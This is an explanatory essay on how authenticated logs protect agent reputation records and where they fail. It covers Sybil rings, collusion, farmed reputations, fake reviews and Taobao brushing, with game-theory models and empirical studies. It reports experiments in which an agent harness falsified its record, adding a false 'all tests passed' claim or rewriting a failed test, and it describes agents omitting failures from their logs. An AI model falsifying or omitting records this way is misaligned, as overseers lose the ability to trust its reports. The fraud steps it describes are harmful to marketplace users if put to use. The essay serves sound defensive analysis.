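# Fabricated and farmed reputations in tamper-evident logs, and what can counter them

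## What does an authenticated log prove, and what can it not prove?

A tamper-evident log is a record in which a reader can detect any change made to an entry after it was written. If the writers also sign their entries, it is an authenticated log. Engineers have built tamper-evident logs for decades to time-stamp documents, support computer forensics and monitor the certificates that secure websites. More recently, they have adapted them to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools and repeats the cycle until it finishes.

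A reputation system collects reports about past dealings, such as a buyer's rating of a seller, and computes a score that strangers use to decide whom to trust. The score may be an average, a count of completed jobs or something more elaborate. Online marketplaces such as eBay have long relied on these systems, and AI agents now need something similar. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes open environments in which agents work through public infrastructure, under no central authority, and deal with counterparties unknown to the organisations that deployed them. An agent there has little except a record of past dealings by which to judge a counterparty. Public registries such as ERC-8004 already hold ratings of AI agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

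An authenticated log protects such ratings once they are recorded, but much of what can go wrong with a reputation happens earlier. The dealing may never have taken place, or both accounts in it may have the same principal (the person or organisation that controls an account or an agent). An entry is genuine only if the dealing took place as described between parties under separate control.

### A log of three entries

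Suppose a marketplace for agents keeps a log with three entries. According to entry 1, agent C translated a contract for D, and D was satisfied. According to entry 2, agent E booked freight for F, and the booking came late. According to entry 3, C summarised a report for G, who was also satisfied.

The simplest protection is a digital signature. D has a private key, which D keeps secret, and a matching public key that anyone can look up. D's software computes the signature, a string of characters, from the private key and the text of entry 1. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If someone changes "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", the check fails. But the signature doesn't prove who holds the key or whether the text is true. It also doesn't protect against removal. If the marketplace drops entry 2, the signatures on entries 1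 and 3 still verify.

A hash chain deals with removal. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives it as well. In a chain, every entry carries the hash of the one before:

- entry 1 carries a row of zeros, because nothing precedes it;
- entry 2 carries the hash of entry 1;
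- entry 3 carries the hash of entry 2.

If somebody changes "late" to "on time" in entry 2, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain at the same place. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes in 1991 to time-stamp digital documents. Schneier and Kelsey later used hashing to protect the entries a computer had written before an intruder took it over.

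The chain has weak points. Nothing follows entry 3, so a change there breaks no link. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agent runs, calls the last row "the single most attractive target in the file" because it holds the final verdict on a run. A plain chain also uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can alter entry 1, recompute every link and leave a log that verifies. Signatures by D, F and G would make this harder, since a forger would need their keys, but they don't hinder an operator who signs everything. The operator can also cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genome designs, notes that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so a log that has lost its third entry looks like one in which only two dealings took place.

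The remedy is for the marketplace to give the hash of entry 3 and the number of entries to somebody it does not control. This record is called a checkpoint. Any later rewrite of the three entries produces a different hash, so comparing it with the outsider's copy reveals the change. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for communication between agent systems with different owners, each side countersigns the other's latest hash whenever they exchange summaries, so each has a checkpoint it can use to show that the other rewrote its log. Other systems send their checkpoints to a time-stamping authority or a public blockchain. Entries added after a checkpoint can still be revised until the next one.

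A Merkle tree makes checkpoints practical for long logs. If the three entries have hashes h1, h2 and h3, the operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12. Since h3 has no partner, the operator hashes it with a copy of itself to get h33. Hashing h12 and h33 together gives the root, which is the only hash the operator needs to publish. To show that entry 1 belongs to the log, the operator supplies h2 and h33. The reader hashes entry 1, hashes the result with h2, hashes that with h33, and compares the final hash with the published root. In a log of a million entries, the same proof takes about twenty hashes, and the reader does not need to see any other entry.

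Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which kinds of tampering each added layer of protection exposes. They generated a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events and tampered with it at ten positions for each kind of attack. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the log's last event. Adding Merkle trees, whose roots had already fixed the contents of each batch, exposed those too. Neither layer exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally valid versions of the log and shows them to different readers. Comparing the log with roots on a public blockchain exposed the fork at all ten positions. Certificate Transparency, the public logging scheme for website certificates, faces the same risk. Seyedkazemi Ardebili recounts that later researchers addressed it with independent witnesses who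 jointly sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it.

All this takes little time or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' complete system adds about 48 microseconds per event, and anchoring 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain costs $2.30 at the fees they assumed. They designed the attacks themselves and the events were mostly artificial, but the cryptography is standard and there is no particular reason to doubt the result.

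### Four properties

A log described as "tamper-proof" or "verified" may have only some of four distinct properties. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was written. *Authorship* means that the holder of a given key signed the entry. *Completeness* means that every event of the relevant kind has an entry. *Genuineness* means that the recorded dealing took place as described between parties under separate control.

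| Tool | Integrity | Authorship | Completeness | Genuineness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Of the signed entry | As far as the key | No | No |
| Hash chain | Except for the last entry and a full rewrite | No | No | No |
| Merkle tree | Once the root is fixed | No | No | No |
| Outside checkpoint | Of everything before it | No | No | No |
| Second record by an outsider | By comparison | No | For events the outsider sees | Only that something took place |

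*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows from an international auditing standard the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). Genuineness requires more than occurrence, because an event can happen exactly as logged and still be one principal dealing with itself.

### Events that never reach the log

An agent that keeps its own log can do ten jobs, botch four and record only the six it completed successfully. The log then shows no failures, and every signature and link in it verifies. Zhao proves that no cryptography applied to the submitted entries can fix this problem.

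Suppose an organisation claims that all of its agent's actions in some period met a policy, and an auditor applies a rule to the records to reach a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. If two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must give the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the histories, so a sound rule must give "undecidable".

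Suppose the audited party could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the rule uses. If it left that violation out of the log, the signed entries, the links between them and any checkpoints held by outsiders would be the same as if the violation had never happened. The log would verify either way, so signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cannot justify the answer "supported".

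The proof holds only if its premise does, and the premise fails once somebody else records every relevant action. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three messages with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own record, shows four. The auditor still cannot tell who sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

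One authenticated violation refutes a claim of perfect conduct, though if the proof relies on an entry being absent from a record, that record must be complete. Zhao writes that "No field reveals an event that was never written", so a long run of good entries cannot establish the claim unless something independent would have revealed any violations missing from the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as "an explicit non-goal" because their recorder protects the events it receives but does not ensure that all events reach it. They suggest that secure hardware could let an outsider confirm that the gateway through which the agent acts is running the published code. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, though they acknowledge that a stolen hardware key or a side channel would still make it possible. Gaps also arise without any bad intent. *NovaFabric* captured every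 model call and tool call expected in its tests, but scored only 0.652 for completeness across all the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios declared, because it does not yet record some kinds of event.

### Entries that were false from the start

In Zhao's model, the audited party may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) for an experiment that tested invented entries as well as missing ones.

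A harness is the code that calls tools on a model's behalf and also writes the record of the run. In one experiment, the harness of aider, a coding assistant, was given a hash chain over its own record and then made to falsify that record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, which claimed that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the record was already false when the harness computed the hash.

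Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness. A proxy recorded every message between harness and model, and another process recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They counted anything that appeared only in the outside log as an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record as a fabrication. Comparing the two exposed all 28 falsehoods.

That test was easy because the experimenters knew what they had planted. A harder test, on 84 runs driven by another vendor's model and with the matching rules fixed beforehand, supports the result. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Careful reading found far fewer alterations. The best of three language models, shown only the harness's record, noticed about half, and a panel of human readers noticed 37%.

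Hardly anyone has a second log to consult. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Signed records still require trust in whoever holds the signing key. *NovaFabric* seals each run in a signed file, or "capsule", but Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that "a key custodian can sign a false capsule, and no downstream check detects it".

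In another experiment, Dai and colleagues built a harness that rewrote a failed test as a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The outside log of model traffic therefore contained the false result. A separate log of running programs exposed the change because it held the test's true exit code. An outside log is evidence only of what passed the point where it was recorded, so on its own it cannot show whether the data was falsified earlier.

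### Two accounts, one principal

Suppose a firm wants to sell an agent's services and opens two accounts, A and B, on a marketplace. A asks B to sort a list of fifty names, and B does. Both accounts sign the entry "B completed A's task well". The marketplace chains the entry to the previous one, includes it in a Merkle tree and deposits the tree's root with an outside witness.

A cautious stranger now checks B's record. A's and B's signatures verify, the links match, the proof leads to the published root, and the witness holds the same root. The record is complete, because A and B had no other dealings. Its wording is also accurate, since B did sort the list well. B has never had a customer, but the stranger concludes that B has satisfied one.

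A second log of the kind that Dai and colleagues built would not expose staged dealings between A and B. Placed between them, it would record a request, some work and a reply, as it would for a real customer, so an outside observer could not tell the difference. This seriously limits the value of adding an independent writer, which is otherwise the best remedy for false and missing entries.

Zhao's proofs concern whether an agent's actions complied with a policy, so they do not cover who controls the other account. The argument from identical records still applies. If A and B belong to one firm in one history and to unrelated owners in another, but both histories leave the same entries, links and checkpoints, a reader with only those records cannot tell the histories apart. Other evidence might distinguish them, such as the source of the money in the two accounts or a receipt signed by the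 service that received the request.

The customer's signature on B's record doesn't earn it extra credit, because a countersignature is valuable when the signers have opposed interests, and A and B do not. Someone who paid for a bad translation, for example, has good reason not to sign a statement that it was good. In *The Civilization Framework*, the systems belong to different owners who may one day be in dispute, so a joint signature on a judgment is sensible evidence. *Bounded Loops* similarly warns that the independence its own checks guarantee is "structural, not statistical". Two components may have separate files and separate write permissions, but if the same model produced both the work and the program that judges it, their errors may well coincide.

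A and B are Sybil identities, accounts that one principal secretly runs as if they were several parties. They also form the smallest possible collusion ring, a group of accounts that create favourable entries for one another. A ring can also have several principals, as when two firms agree to praise each other's agents. A search for common ownership would not detect that kind of ring.

The effect on a reputation score can be large. Suppose three real customers have rated B 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, for an average of 3.0. Twenty top ratings from A raise the average to 4.7, and all twenty pass every check in the log.

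The ring is one method of reputation farming, which means building up a favourable record with little effort in order to use it later. Farming does not always need false entries. B could sort lists for a hundred real strangers, free of charge, and then apply for a job that involves handling money. The hundred entries would have integrity, authorship, completeness and genuineness, but they would provide almost no evidence of whether B can be trusted with money.

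## How does a ring gain from recording dealings among its own members?

B, the account with A for a confederate, can mislead a reader in four ways with entries that pass every check on the log.

- The dealing never happened. A and B both sign an entry about a translation that nobody made.
- Confederates staged the dealing, as A and B did with the sorted list.
- The dealing was real but the seller bought the verdict. An independent customer receives a poor translation, accepts a refund and signs a top rating in return.
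- The dealing was real, the verdict honest and the job trivial, but B is saving up such entries for a later fraud.

Each of these dealings calls for different evidence. An outside record like the one Dai and colleagues kept would expose the missing translation, because the observer would have seen no work pass between the parties. Knowing who controls A and B would expose the staged job if one firm owns both. Neither kind of evidence helps with a refund paid through another channel, or with trivial jobs that were honestly done.

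Confederates can also build reputations faster than honest participants, because they can generate verifiable feedback more quickly, as Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. Researchers have observed this in Maze, a file-sharing system. One defence in the survey, TrustGuard, accepts a rating only with a signed identifier from the other party as proof that a transaction took place. This helps against selfish individuals, but Hoffman and colleagues judge it ineffective against coalitions, whose members can supply one another with the proofs.

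### The donation game

In the theory of indirect reciprocity, a good record is worth having because people help those who are known to help others. The theory is one explanation of why people often help strangers who cannot repay them. A simple model of this is the donation game, in which a donor meets a recipient and may give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Either way, observers then rate the donor good or bad, and later donors consult the rating.

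Suppose an honest donor gives up c = 1 to help a stranger, who gains b = 3. The donor gets only a good reputation, which is useful if a later donor knows about it and helps them in turn. If that happens with probability q, the expected return is 3q, which exceeds the 1 given up when q is above one third. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks* (Stannat, 2020) gives the general condition that indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation only if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b.

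q doesn't matter to A and B. When A helps B, A loses 1 and B gains 3, so the pair is 2 better off, and the log records A's generosity. When B returns the favour, the pair gains another 2 and the log records B's generosity too. Each account is now 2 ahead and has a good reputation, and no stranger has received anything. In a ring of ten accounts where each member helps every other member once, the members create 90 favourable entries and gain 180 in total.

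An honest donor's good reputation is informative because the donor gave something up to earn it. Ring members only appear to make this sacrifice, since the benefit goes to another member.

The profit of 2 per entry depends on the help being useful, and often it won't be. In a pure transfer, A pays B one coin and B receives one coin, so b equals c and the pair's wealth stays the same. B can then send the coin back, which gives both accounts a record of paying. If A orders a sorted list that nobody needs, b is zero and the pair loses c, the cost of the computing. That loss may be small, and the pair can choose the cheapest task the marketplace accepts, though a fee on each entry would add to it.

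### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

Image scoring, the simplest way to rate donors, marks everyone who helps as good and everyone who refuses as bad. Its well-known defect is that a donor who refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as one who refuses an honest person. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, find that people who help only those with good reputations cannot persist under this rule, because people who help everyone do better and spread.

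More demanding rules, or norms, also depend on the recipient's standing. Masuda (2012) compares image scoring with three of them in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
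|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Judging help by who received it does not stop a ring whose members already look good. Under all four norms, anyone who helps a good recipient earns good standing, so once members A and B both look good, every dealing between them counts in their favour. A reader who checks B's standing before giving A credit finds only more entries that A and B wrote.

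The norms differ in how hard it is for a ring to get started. Suppose all newcomers begin with a bad reputation. Under image scoring or simple standing, A becomes good by helping B, even though B is bad. Under stern judging, A can become good by refusing to help B, which requires no sacrifice, and B can then become good by helping A. Only shunning forces the ring to deal with an outsider, because under that norm nobody can earn a good reputation by helping or refusing a bad recipient. Even then, one such act is enough for the whole ring. One member can give up c to help a reputable stranger, and the others can then earn good reputations by helping that member and one another.

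Shunning also harms honest people, who lose their good reputation for refusing a cheat. Masuda notes that in populations without groups, shunning can sustain full cooperation if everybody starts with a good reputation and the number of rounds is finite, or if reputations are partly invisible. If everybody started with a good reputation, the ring would not have to make even its one payment.

In any case, it isn't clear that readers would check the recipient. Experiments have produced mixed findings on whether people use such information, according to Tateishi and Imada's *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026).

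### Good conduct that stays inside the ring

The members of a ring may treat one another very well. Their log then accurately records what they did but is useless to a stranger. Masuda's model shows that such an arrangement can last.

The model has infinitely many groups, and a donor meets a member of the same group with probability r. People know the individual reputations of their own group's members but judge everyone else by a single reputation for the whole group. Observers may use one norm for dealings between members, another for a member's dealings with outsiders, and a third for rating other groups. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norms and behaviour for stability, meaning that a single person who behaved differently would earn less. In 588 stable combinations, people cooperated enough to earn a positive payoff, but only if b times r exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, more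 than a third of all meetings must be inside the group.

Some of these combinations produce full cooperation, with a payoff of b − c per round. In others, members always help one another but never outsiders, and the payoff falls to r(b − c). If half of all meetings are inside the group, that is 1 per round instead of 2. Every member of such a group still has a good personal reputation, because the group's own observers don't count refusals to help outsiders against anyone.

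This depends on a double standard. When Masuda required observers to apply the same norm to all three kinds of dealing, only full cooperation remained stable. The reader of a marketplace log can't readily judge conduct towards outsiders by the standard used for insiders, because the log usually contains only completed jobs. If B turns away every stranger, no entry records it. Masuda's outsiders also know who belongs to which group, and in the main version of the model they ignore what a group's members do for one another. The reader of B's record can't discount A's dealings with B in this way without knowing that A is in B's group.

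Entries from inside a ring are no evidence of how its members treat outsiders. Suppose half of all accounts treat everybody well, and the other half treat only confederates well. Both kinds help a confederate whenever they can, so an entry recording such help is equally likely from either. After twenty such entries, or two thousand, the probability that B treats outsiders well is still one half. Now suppose B serves one real outsider, a job that accounts of the first kind do properly nine times in ten and the others one time in ten. If the job goes well, the probability rises to 90%. One dealing with an outsider can therefore be stronger evidence than any number of dealings inside the ring, provided the reader can tell which is which.

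Groups can come to favour their own members even without a deliberate bias like Masuda's double standard. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, everyone applies the same norm to everyone, but each group shares its own list of reputations, and the lists occasionally contain errors. If two groups disagree about C, a person who helps C looks good to one group and may look bad to the other. If observers get one rating in a hundred wrong and half of all meetings are inside a group, then under simple standing people look good to their own group 99% of the time and to other groups about 97% of the time. Under stern judging, where helping a "bad" person is itself bad, the figure for other groups drops to 50%. A cluster of accounts that praise one another and have poor reputations elsewhere is therefore not proof of a conspiracy.

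### False reports

In these models, observers can make mistakes but never lie. *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) adds lying. In its simulation, random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players also start rumours and pass them on, and each of 39 strategies combines a way of playing with a way of handling rumours. The strategies include "advisors", who cooperate and warn others about cheats, and "liars", who cheat and spread the rumour that they themselves are cooperative.

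The advisors usually keep the liars out, even though an advisor and a liar seldom meet twice. The advisors fail when correct rumours rarely arrive and false ones spread quickly. A ring can create similar conditions because it can write praise as fast as it likes, while nobody can write a warning until someone has been harmed.

Liars cannot displace a stricter kind of advisor, who spreads rumours only from players who have cooperated with him. Players who rely only on their own experience do worse and are displaced by the liars. The stricter rule suits a marketplace well, since a buyer can give more weight to accounts that have served the buyer honestly. But the simulated liars always cheat, whereas a real confederate, A, could do one small job properly for the buyer and then recommend B. Hoffman and colleagues report that attackers who also deal honestly with others are called "moles". Nakamaru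 and Seki (2016), in *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism*, later modelled several types of false information and how listeners assess it.

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) reports a less hopeful result. Players in its simulation keep private lists of reputations and update them by asking others. A player may report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse every reputation. At the start, 80% of players report honestly and 80% cooperate with players who have good reputations. Out of 1,700 runs for each norm, cooperation survived in 96 under simple standing, 89 under shunning, 2 under image scoring and none under stern judging. Raising both starting shares to 90% made little difference.

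Számadó and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's lack of any reward for honest reporting. Liars don't profit either, so the mix of honest and dishonest reporters drifts at random until the reputations are worthless. Members of a ring have a stronger motive to lie, because they benefit from what they write about one another. *Nasty and Noble Notes* gave some participants a similar motive in its experiments. When a participant's earnings depended on how a third person fared, falsely reporting that this person had cooperated could earn the participant €6 instead of nothing. The customer who accepts a refund for a top rating similarly gains from what they report.

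In Számadó and colleagues' model, honest players adopt a lie and repeat it as their own opinion. An authenticated log would remove part of this problem because signed entries let a reader trace the claim to the account that first made it, but signing gives the account's owner no reason to tell the truth.

### Many small deals, then one large fraud

Suppose B sorts lists for real strangers at $2 a job, and each job costs B $1.50. After a hundred jobs, B has made $50 and has a hundred honest good ratings. A new customer sees the perfect record and pays $5,000 in advance for a large job, but B keeps the money and delivers nothing.

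If every entry counts the same, B's score falls from 100% to 100 out of 101, or 99%, which the next customer may well see as excellent. If the marketplace weights each entry by the sum involved, the score falls to under 4%, because B has done $200 of honest work and committed $5,000 of fraud. Equal weighting invites this fraud because B can build the score on small jobs, where cheating would gain little, and then use it to cheat on a large one.

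The prospect of future business could still keep B honest. If large jobs also bring a profit of 25%, an honest $5,000 job earns $1,250, so B does better by staying honest if it expects more than three further jobs of that size and doesn't mind the wait. If B expects only $2 jobs, it would need thousands of them to make up the difference. The sequence therefore appeals most to someone who plans to leave anyway, and leaving is easy where a new account costs little. Hoffman and colleagues call returning under a new identity "whitewashing", and report that attackers who behave well until their reputation is worth exploiting are called "traitors".

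An attacker also gains when old entries count as much as new ones, because a long good history then outweighs a recent fraud and the attacker can repeat it for some time. CORE, a reputation system for wireless networks that Hoffman and colleagues describe, gives older observations more weight so that an occasional lapse does little harm to an honest machine, but this also protects a traitor. TrustGuard instead gives recent bad conduct more weight, which catches a traitor sooner but makes false accusations more damaging. Members of a ring can also take turns cheating. Some behave well and prop up the reputations of those who cheat, and they swap roles when the cheats' scores have fallen too low. Hoffman and colleagues call this an oscillation attack.

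Before the fraud, B's score was 100% by any method, so neither kind of weighting would have warned the customer who lost the $5,000. The warning sign was that B had handled $200 in total and was asking for twenty-five times as much. A marketplace could show that total beside the score, or limit the size of a job to what an account has already handled honestly. This makes fraud considerably harder for a seller who patiently builds a record from small honest jobs. It does very little to stop A and B, because A can pay B $5,000 for a staged job and B can return the money by another route. The pair loses only the fees, and B gains a record of handling $5,000 well.

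## What did fake reviews and sock puppets gain, and for whom?

Staged dealings are much older than AI agents. In 2004, a fault on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, and several of them were the books' own authors and publishers (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, *Promotional Reviews*, 2014). Researchers have since measured what sellers gained from such reviews, what they paid for them and how often anyone caught them. Some of the sites they studied let anyone write a review, while others accepted reviews only from buyers, which made false reviews more expensive but did not prevent them.

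### Hotels and restaurants

A good fake looks like an honest review, so nobody can simply count the fakes. Mayzlin and colleagues instead compared two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. A hotelier who wanted a false review on Expedia therefore had to pay for a room by credit card, which also revealed a name to the site.

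Mayzlin and colleagues collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in large American cities in October 2011. The average rating was 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but this difference is weak evidence of fraud because the two sites may attract different people. They therefore looked at whether the difference between the sites was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating.

A hotel's incentive to fake reviews depends on who owns it. Fake praise helps only the hotel it describes, but an owner of forty hotels who is caught may suffer at all forty. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a public warning on that hotel and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. An independent hotel with a small owner risks much less. It also has a reason to post fake negative reviews of its neighbours, since a traveller put off by one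 hotel may well book another nearby.

The table shows how each circumstance changed the share of extreme reviews on TripAdvisor relative to the share on Expedia.

| Circumstance | Reviews affected | Change, in percentage points | Average share on TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel is independent, not part of a chain | Five-star | +2.4 | 31% |
| Hotel's owner has several hotels | Five-star | −3.1 | 31% |
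| Independent hotel within 500 metres, compared with no neighbour | One- and two-star | +4.7 | 25% |

An independent hotel with a small owner thus had a share of five-star reviews about 5.5 percentage points higher than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, so the difference amounts to about seven extra positive reviews. The same calculation gives about six extra negative reviews for a hotel next to an independent one with a small owner.

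TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels better than Expedia's users do, and Mayzlin and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for the five-star reviews. This explanation is less plausible for the result for neighbours, because guests seldom know who owns the hotel next door, and it is difficult to see why they would mark a hotel down for it on one site and not on the other. But the method measures only differences between hotels, so it would find nothing if every hotel bought five reviews.

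Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, took a more direct approach with restaurants. Their stand-in for fraud was the reviews that the review site Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. An early version of the study, which Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported, found that restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post false praise of themselves. Faking was more common where there was competition nearby, both as self-praise and as attacks on rivals, and less common among chains. The 16% figure depends on Yelp's filter, which may remove honest reviews and miss the best fakes. Still, the restaurant and hotel studies reached similar conclusions using quite different ways of identifying fraud.

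### Amazon reviewers who really bought the product

Requiring a purchase works well only while the seller can't easily refund it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers refunded reviewers' purchases. On an average day in 2020, it found about 23 such groups, with some 16,000 members and 568 review requests each, though members often belonged to several groups.

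A seller posts a photograph of the product and a few search words. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, pays the full price, usually waits ten days and then posts a five-star review, preferably with long text and pictures. In many cases the reviewer has not opened the box. The seller refunds the price through PayPal once the review appears. About 15% of the products also carried a commission, averaging $6.24. Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase", which is accurate because the reviewer did buy the product.

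He and colleagues had research assistants pick about 1,500 products from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020. Few were new products that needed a first review. Only 94 had been on sale for less than a month, and half had at least 45 reviews when the sellers were first seen recruiting. The products' average rating at that point was 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have produced some of the high ratings. Hardly any of the sellers were well-known brands.

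The campaigns worked at first. Weekly reviews nearly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. The products also appeared higher in Amazon's search results.

Part of this may have had other causes, since many sellers cut their prices and advertised more at the same time. He et al. separated the effects by using Amazon's unusually large deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting within a couple of weeks of the deletion, and they got little or no increase in reviews for their money. He et al. compared these products with similar ones whose sellers recruited at other times.

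Amazon ranks products by sales, so a lower number is better. Once recruiting began, the rank number of the unlucky products rose by about 22%, while that of the others fell by about 16%. The reviews therefore made a product's rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. (He and colleagues give 45.5%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the smaller number.) The group was small, at 74 products, and the purge fell in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when shopping was unusual. But the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with an imaginary purge four weeks earlier or later, so the pandemic is an unlikely explanation.

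Ratings and the flow of reviews began to fall within about two weeks of a campaign's end, and the products finished with lower average ratings than they had when recruiting started. Sales also dropped. Only the improvement in search ranking lasted, for at least two months. Customers who had believed the reviews left more and more one-star ratings. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign started, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. The new one-star reviews used words such as "broke", "return" and "waste money" more often than earlier one-star reviews of the same products did.

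Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, and it seems to have chosen fairly well, since most of the deleted reviews had five stars. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review was posted, by which time most campaigns were over.

A fake review on Amazon is expensive for the seller, because the reviewer keeps the goods. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller loses the $15 plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, or about $19.40 per review. The seller can recover this with 2.4 additional sales to real customers, He and colleagues estimate. Sellers on Amazon seldom attack one another with fake reviews, because a seller would have to pay a rival the full price to post a verified one-star review, and customers put off by the review might buy from someone else.

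### Brushing

On Taobao, the largest Chinese marketplace for small sellers, false purchases were far cheaper because sellers didn't ship the goods. Brokers ran websites where sellers hired strangers to place orders, a practice known as brushing. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015) monitored five of these websites for two months in early 2014 and recorded 219,165 brushing tasks from 11,130 sellers, for goods priced at about $3.5 million in total.

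A typical order went through these steps:

1. The seller deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the broker, and describes the task.
2. A worker accepts it, searches Taobao for the product, looks at three other shops first, lingers on the seller's page and perhaps asks a question in the chat.
3. The worker places the order and pays the full price to Alipay, Taobao's payment service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery.
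4. The seller buys an unused parcel-tracking number from the broker for 40 to 70 cents and enters it on Taobao as proof of dispatch.
5. A few days later the worker confirms that the goods have arrived and leaves top ratings and a warm review. Alipay releases the money to the seller.
6. The broker repays the worker from the seller's deposit and adds 80% of the commission.

Some sellers sent an empty parcel, but most sent nothing. Empty parcels were part of about 7% of tasks on the broker's site where they were most common, and three of the five sites had none.

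Such an order is fake because nobody sold anything, but Taobao's record of it looks flawless. A real person used the buyer's account, a real payment settled, a delivery company issued the tracking number, and the buyer confirmed receipt. The buyer and seller were strangers who had met through a broker, so there was no common owner to find.

Brushing requires some trust among the participants. A worker could take the commission and then complain to Taobao to get a second refund, and a seller could refuse to repay the worker. Brokers dealt with both risks by holding the seller's money, and some sellers would hire only workers who had left a deposit. These measures didn't protect anyone from the brokers themselves, at least two of whom reportedly disappeared with millions of dollars belonging to their customers.

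The average commission was between 28 and 38 cents, depending on the site. Including the tracking number, an order for physical goods cost the seller roughly 70 cents to $1.10. Each completed order with a good rating added one point to the shop's reputation, so a point cost the same amount. One broker sold points in bulk to sellers who handed over control of their shops, charging $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001, or about 21 cents a point for the larger package.

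Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 of the brushing shops on Taobao and chose 4,000 other shops at random, with the same mix of ages and trades. They compared how many reputation points clothing shops of similar age gained over four weeks. The median brushing shop gained between 22 and 30 points. The median ordinary shop gained none, because about half of the ordinary shops made no sale that earned a point. The top quarter of brushing shops gained at least 50 to 82 points, and the top quarter of ordinary shops gained at least 5 to 8. Xu and colleagues base their statement that brushing is ten times faster on this difference. The bulk service was faster still, delivering each order within a day, including one for 1,001 points.

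These figures measure reputation, not income. Shops that brush may also have more ambitious owners, who would have sold more anyway. For the twelve bulk-service users that Xu and colleagues identified, reputation stayed flat for 10 to 15 days after the jump, so the added points did not immediately bring a surge of real customers. Taobao punished only 89 of the 4,109 identified shops (2.2%), by resetting their reputation to zero or closing them, though it caught two of the twelve bulk buyers.

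Xu said in an article by his university, William & Mary, that he knew of no brushing on Amazon or eBay, but warned that sellers there had the same motives. The Facebook groups that He and colleagues later entered support his warning, although Amazon's reviewers, unlike those in brushing, received a product.

### Sock puppets and purchased stars

In a discussion, someone who runs sock puppets can gain the appearance that several people agree. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Cheng and colleagues (2017) searched nine communities that comment on news and other websites for accounts that repeatedly posted in the same discussions, from the same internet address and close together in time. They found 3,656 sock puppets in 1,623 groups, so most groups were pairs, like the ring of A and B.

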